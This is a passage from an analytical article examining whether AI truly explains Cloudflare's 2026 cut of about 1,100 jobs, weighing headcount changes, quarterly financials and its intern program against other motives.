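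The founders may also have wanted to impress investors and customers. "Many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns," Helen Poitevin of Gartner told the press that month, adding that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return". If Cloudflare hoped to please shareholders immediately, it failed, but it also had a reason to impress customers, because it sells infrastructure for agents. The founders' email repeats its sales argument that the company is its own "most demanding customer". Cloudflare therefore has more reason than most companies to describe an ordinary reorganization as a consequence of AI. Prince said in August that questions about the May claims were one reason for releasing Cloudflare OS as open source, and that many large companies had responded enthusiastically.

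When Angelo asked Cloudflare for comment, the company referred to the op-ed and the founders' email. Prince responds to the suspicion of cost-cutting by saying that the company wanted to change the kind of work people do, not reduce headcount, and that it had a record number of open positions in "areas that drive growth". Cloudflare's total spending continued to rise afterward, which gives him some support. But growing companies also moved money from administration to engineering and sales before AI, so the open positions do not show that AI made the move possible.

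These causes probably all contributed. The founders probably came to believe that AI would let them run the company with fewer managers and administrators, and AI had probably begun to do some of that work. Fast hiring had left more people to cut, and the savings made the decision easier. Cloudflare has not published enough to show how many of the 1,100 jobs it would have cut without AI.

### Headcount and results since May

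At the end of June, Cloudflare had 4,700 employees, 783 fewer than in March, and planned to complete the remaining cuts by the end of September. If nobody had joined since March, at least 317 people would still have been due to leave. But the company was hiring and had bought the software firm VoidZero in June, so the number who had already left was probably higher than 783.

Revenue per employee rose by 27% between the first and second quarters, based on headcount at the end of each. This is weak evidence that AI made staff more productive, because customers mostly pay under contracts signed earlier. A company that dismissed people at random would see a similar rise in its first quarter without them.

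The adjusted figures in the table leave out severance and the cost of paying employees in shares.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating expenses | Share of revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $639.8 million | 34% | $393 million | 61% | 11.4% |
| April to June | $696.1 million | 36% | $413 million | 59% | 13.8% |
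| July to September | $782.5 million | 39% | about $430 million | 55% | 17.5% |

MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) says that Cloudflare grew "while reducing costs". Its operating expenses fell as a share of revenue but rose in dollars in both quarters after it announced the cuts, so increases in other spending at least offset what it saved on the people who left.

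With all costs included, the company was still losing money. Cloudflare (2026) reported an operating loss of $205.7 million for the second quarter, most of it from the restructuring. The third-quarter operating loss was $67.9 million, according to Eastmoney's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports a net loss of $34.1 million for that quarter, larger than a year earlier.

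The 39% growth was the fastest in almost four years, and the shares rose more than 15% in late trading. The results are strong evidence that losing a fifth of its staff didn't cripple Cloudflare, at least in the first five months, but much weaker evidence that AI had replaced those people. MarketWatch attributes the growth to demand for protection against AI-driven attacks, which would have brought in customers even if Cloudflare had kept its middle managers. Mistakes in auditing, contracts or compliance can also take years to be discovered.

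Cloudflare's hiring as it grows will be a better test. Prince's argument implies that engineering and sales will expand while finance, legal and middle management stay small. If the company gradually refills those jobs, perhaps under new titles, the cuts will look more like an ordinary correction after fast hiring.

### The interns

In September 2025, eight months before the cuts, Cloudflare (2025) announced a goal of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026. The number refers to 1.1.1.1, the address of the company's free service for looking up websites, and is only coincidentally close to the number of jobs the company later cut.

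Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026), published on 5 October, reports that more than 750 interns had worked on products across 48 teams, about two-thirds of the goal. It presents them as proof that AI "amplifies human potential, rather than replacing it". Five months earlier, Cloudflare had given AI as its reason for cutting 1,100 jobs.

The two statements are compatible if one accepts Prince's division of the staff, since Cloudflare calls the interns "builders" and he says most of those who left were measurers. The program shows that Cloudflare still wanted inexperienced people at a time when many expected AI to take over junior work first. But interns are temporary, and if each stayed for 12 weeks, 750 of them would do about as much work as 173 full-year employees. The number who get permanent positions would be better evidence of whether AI has left jobs for beginners.
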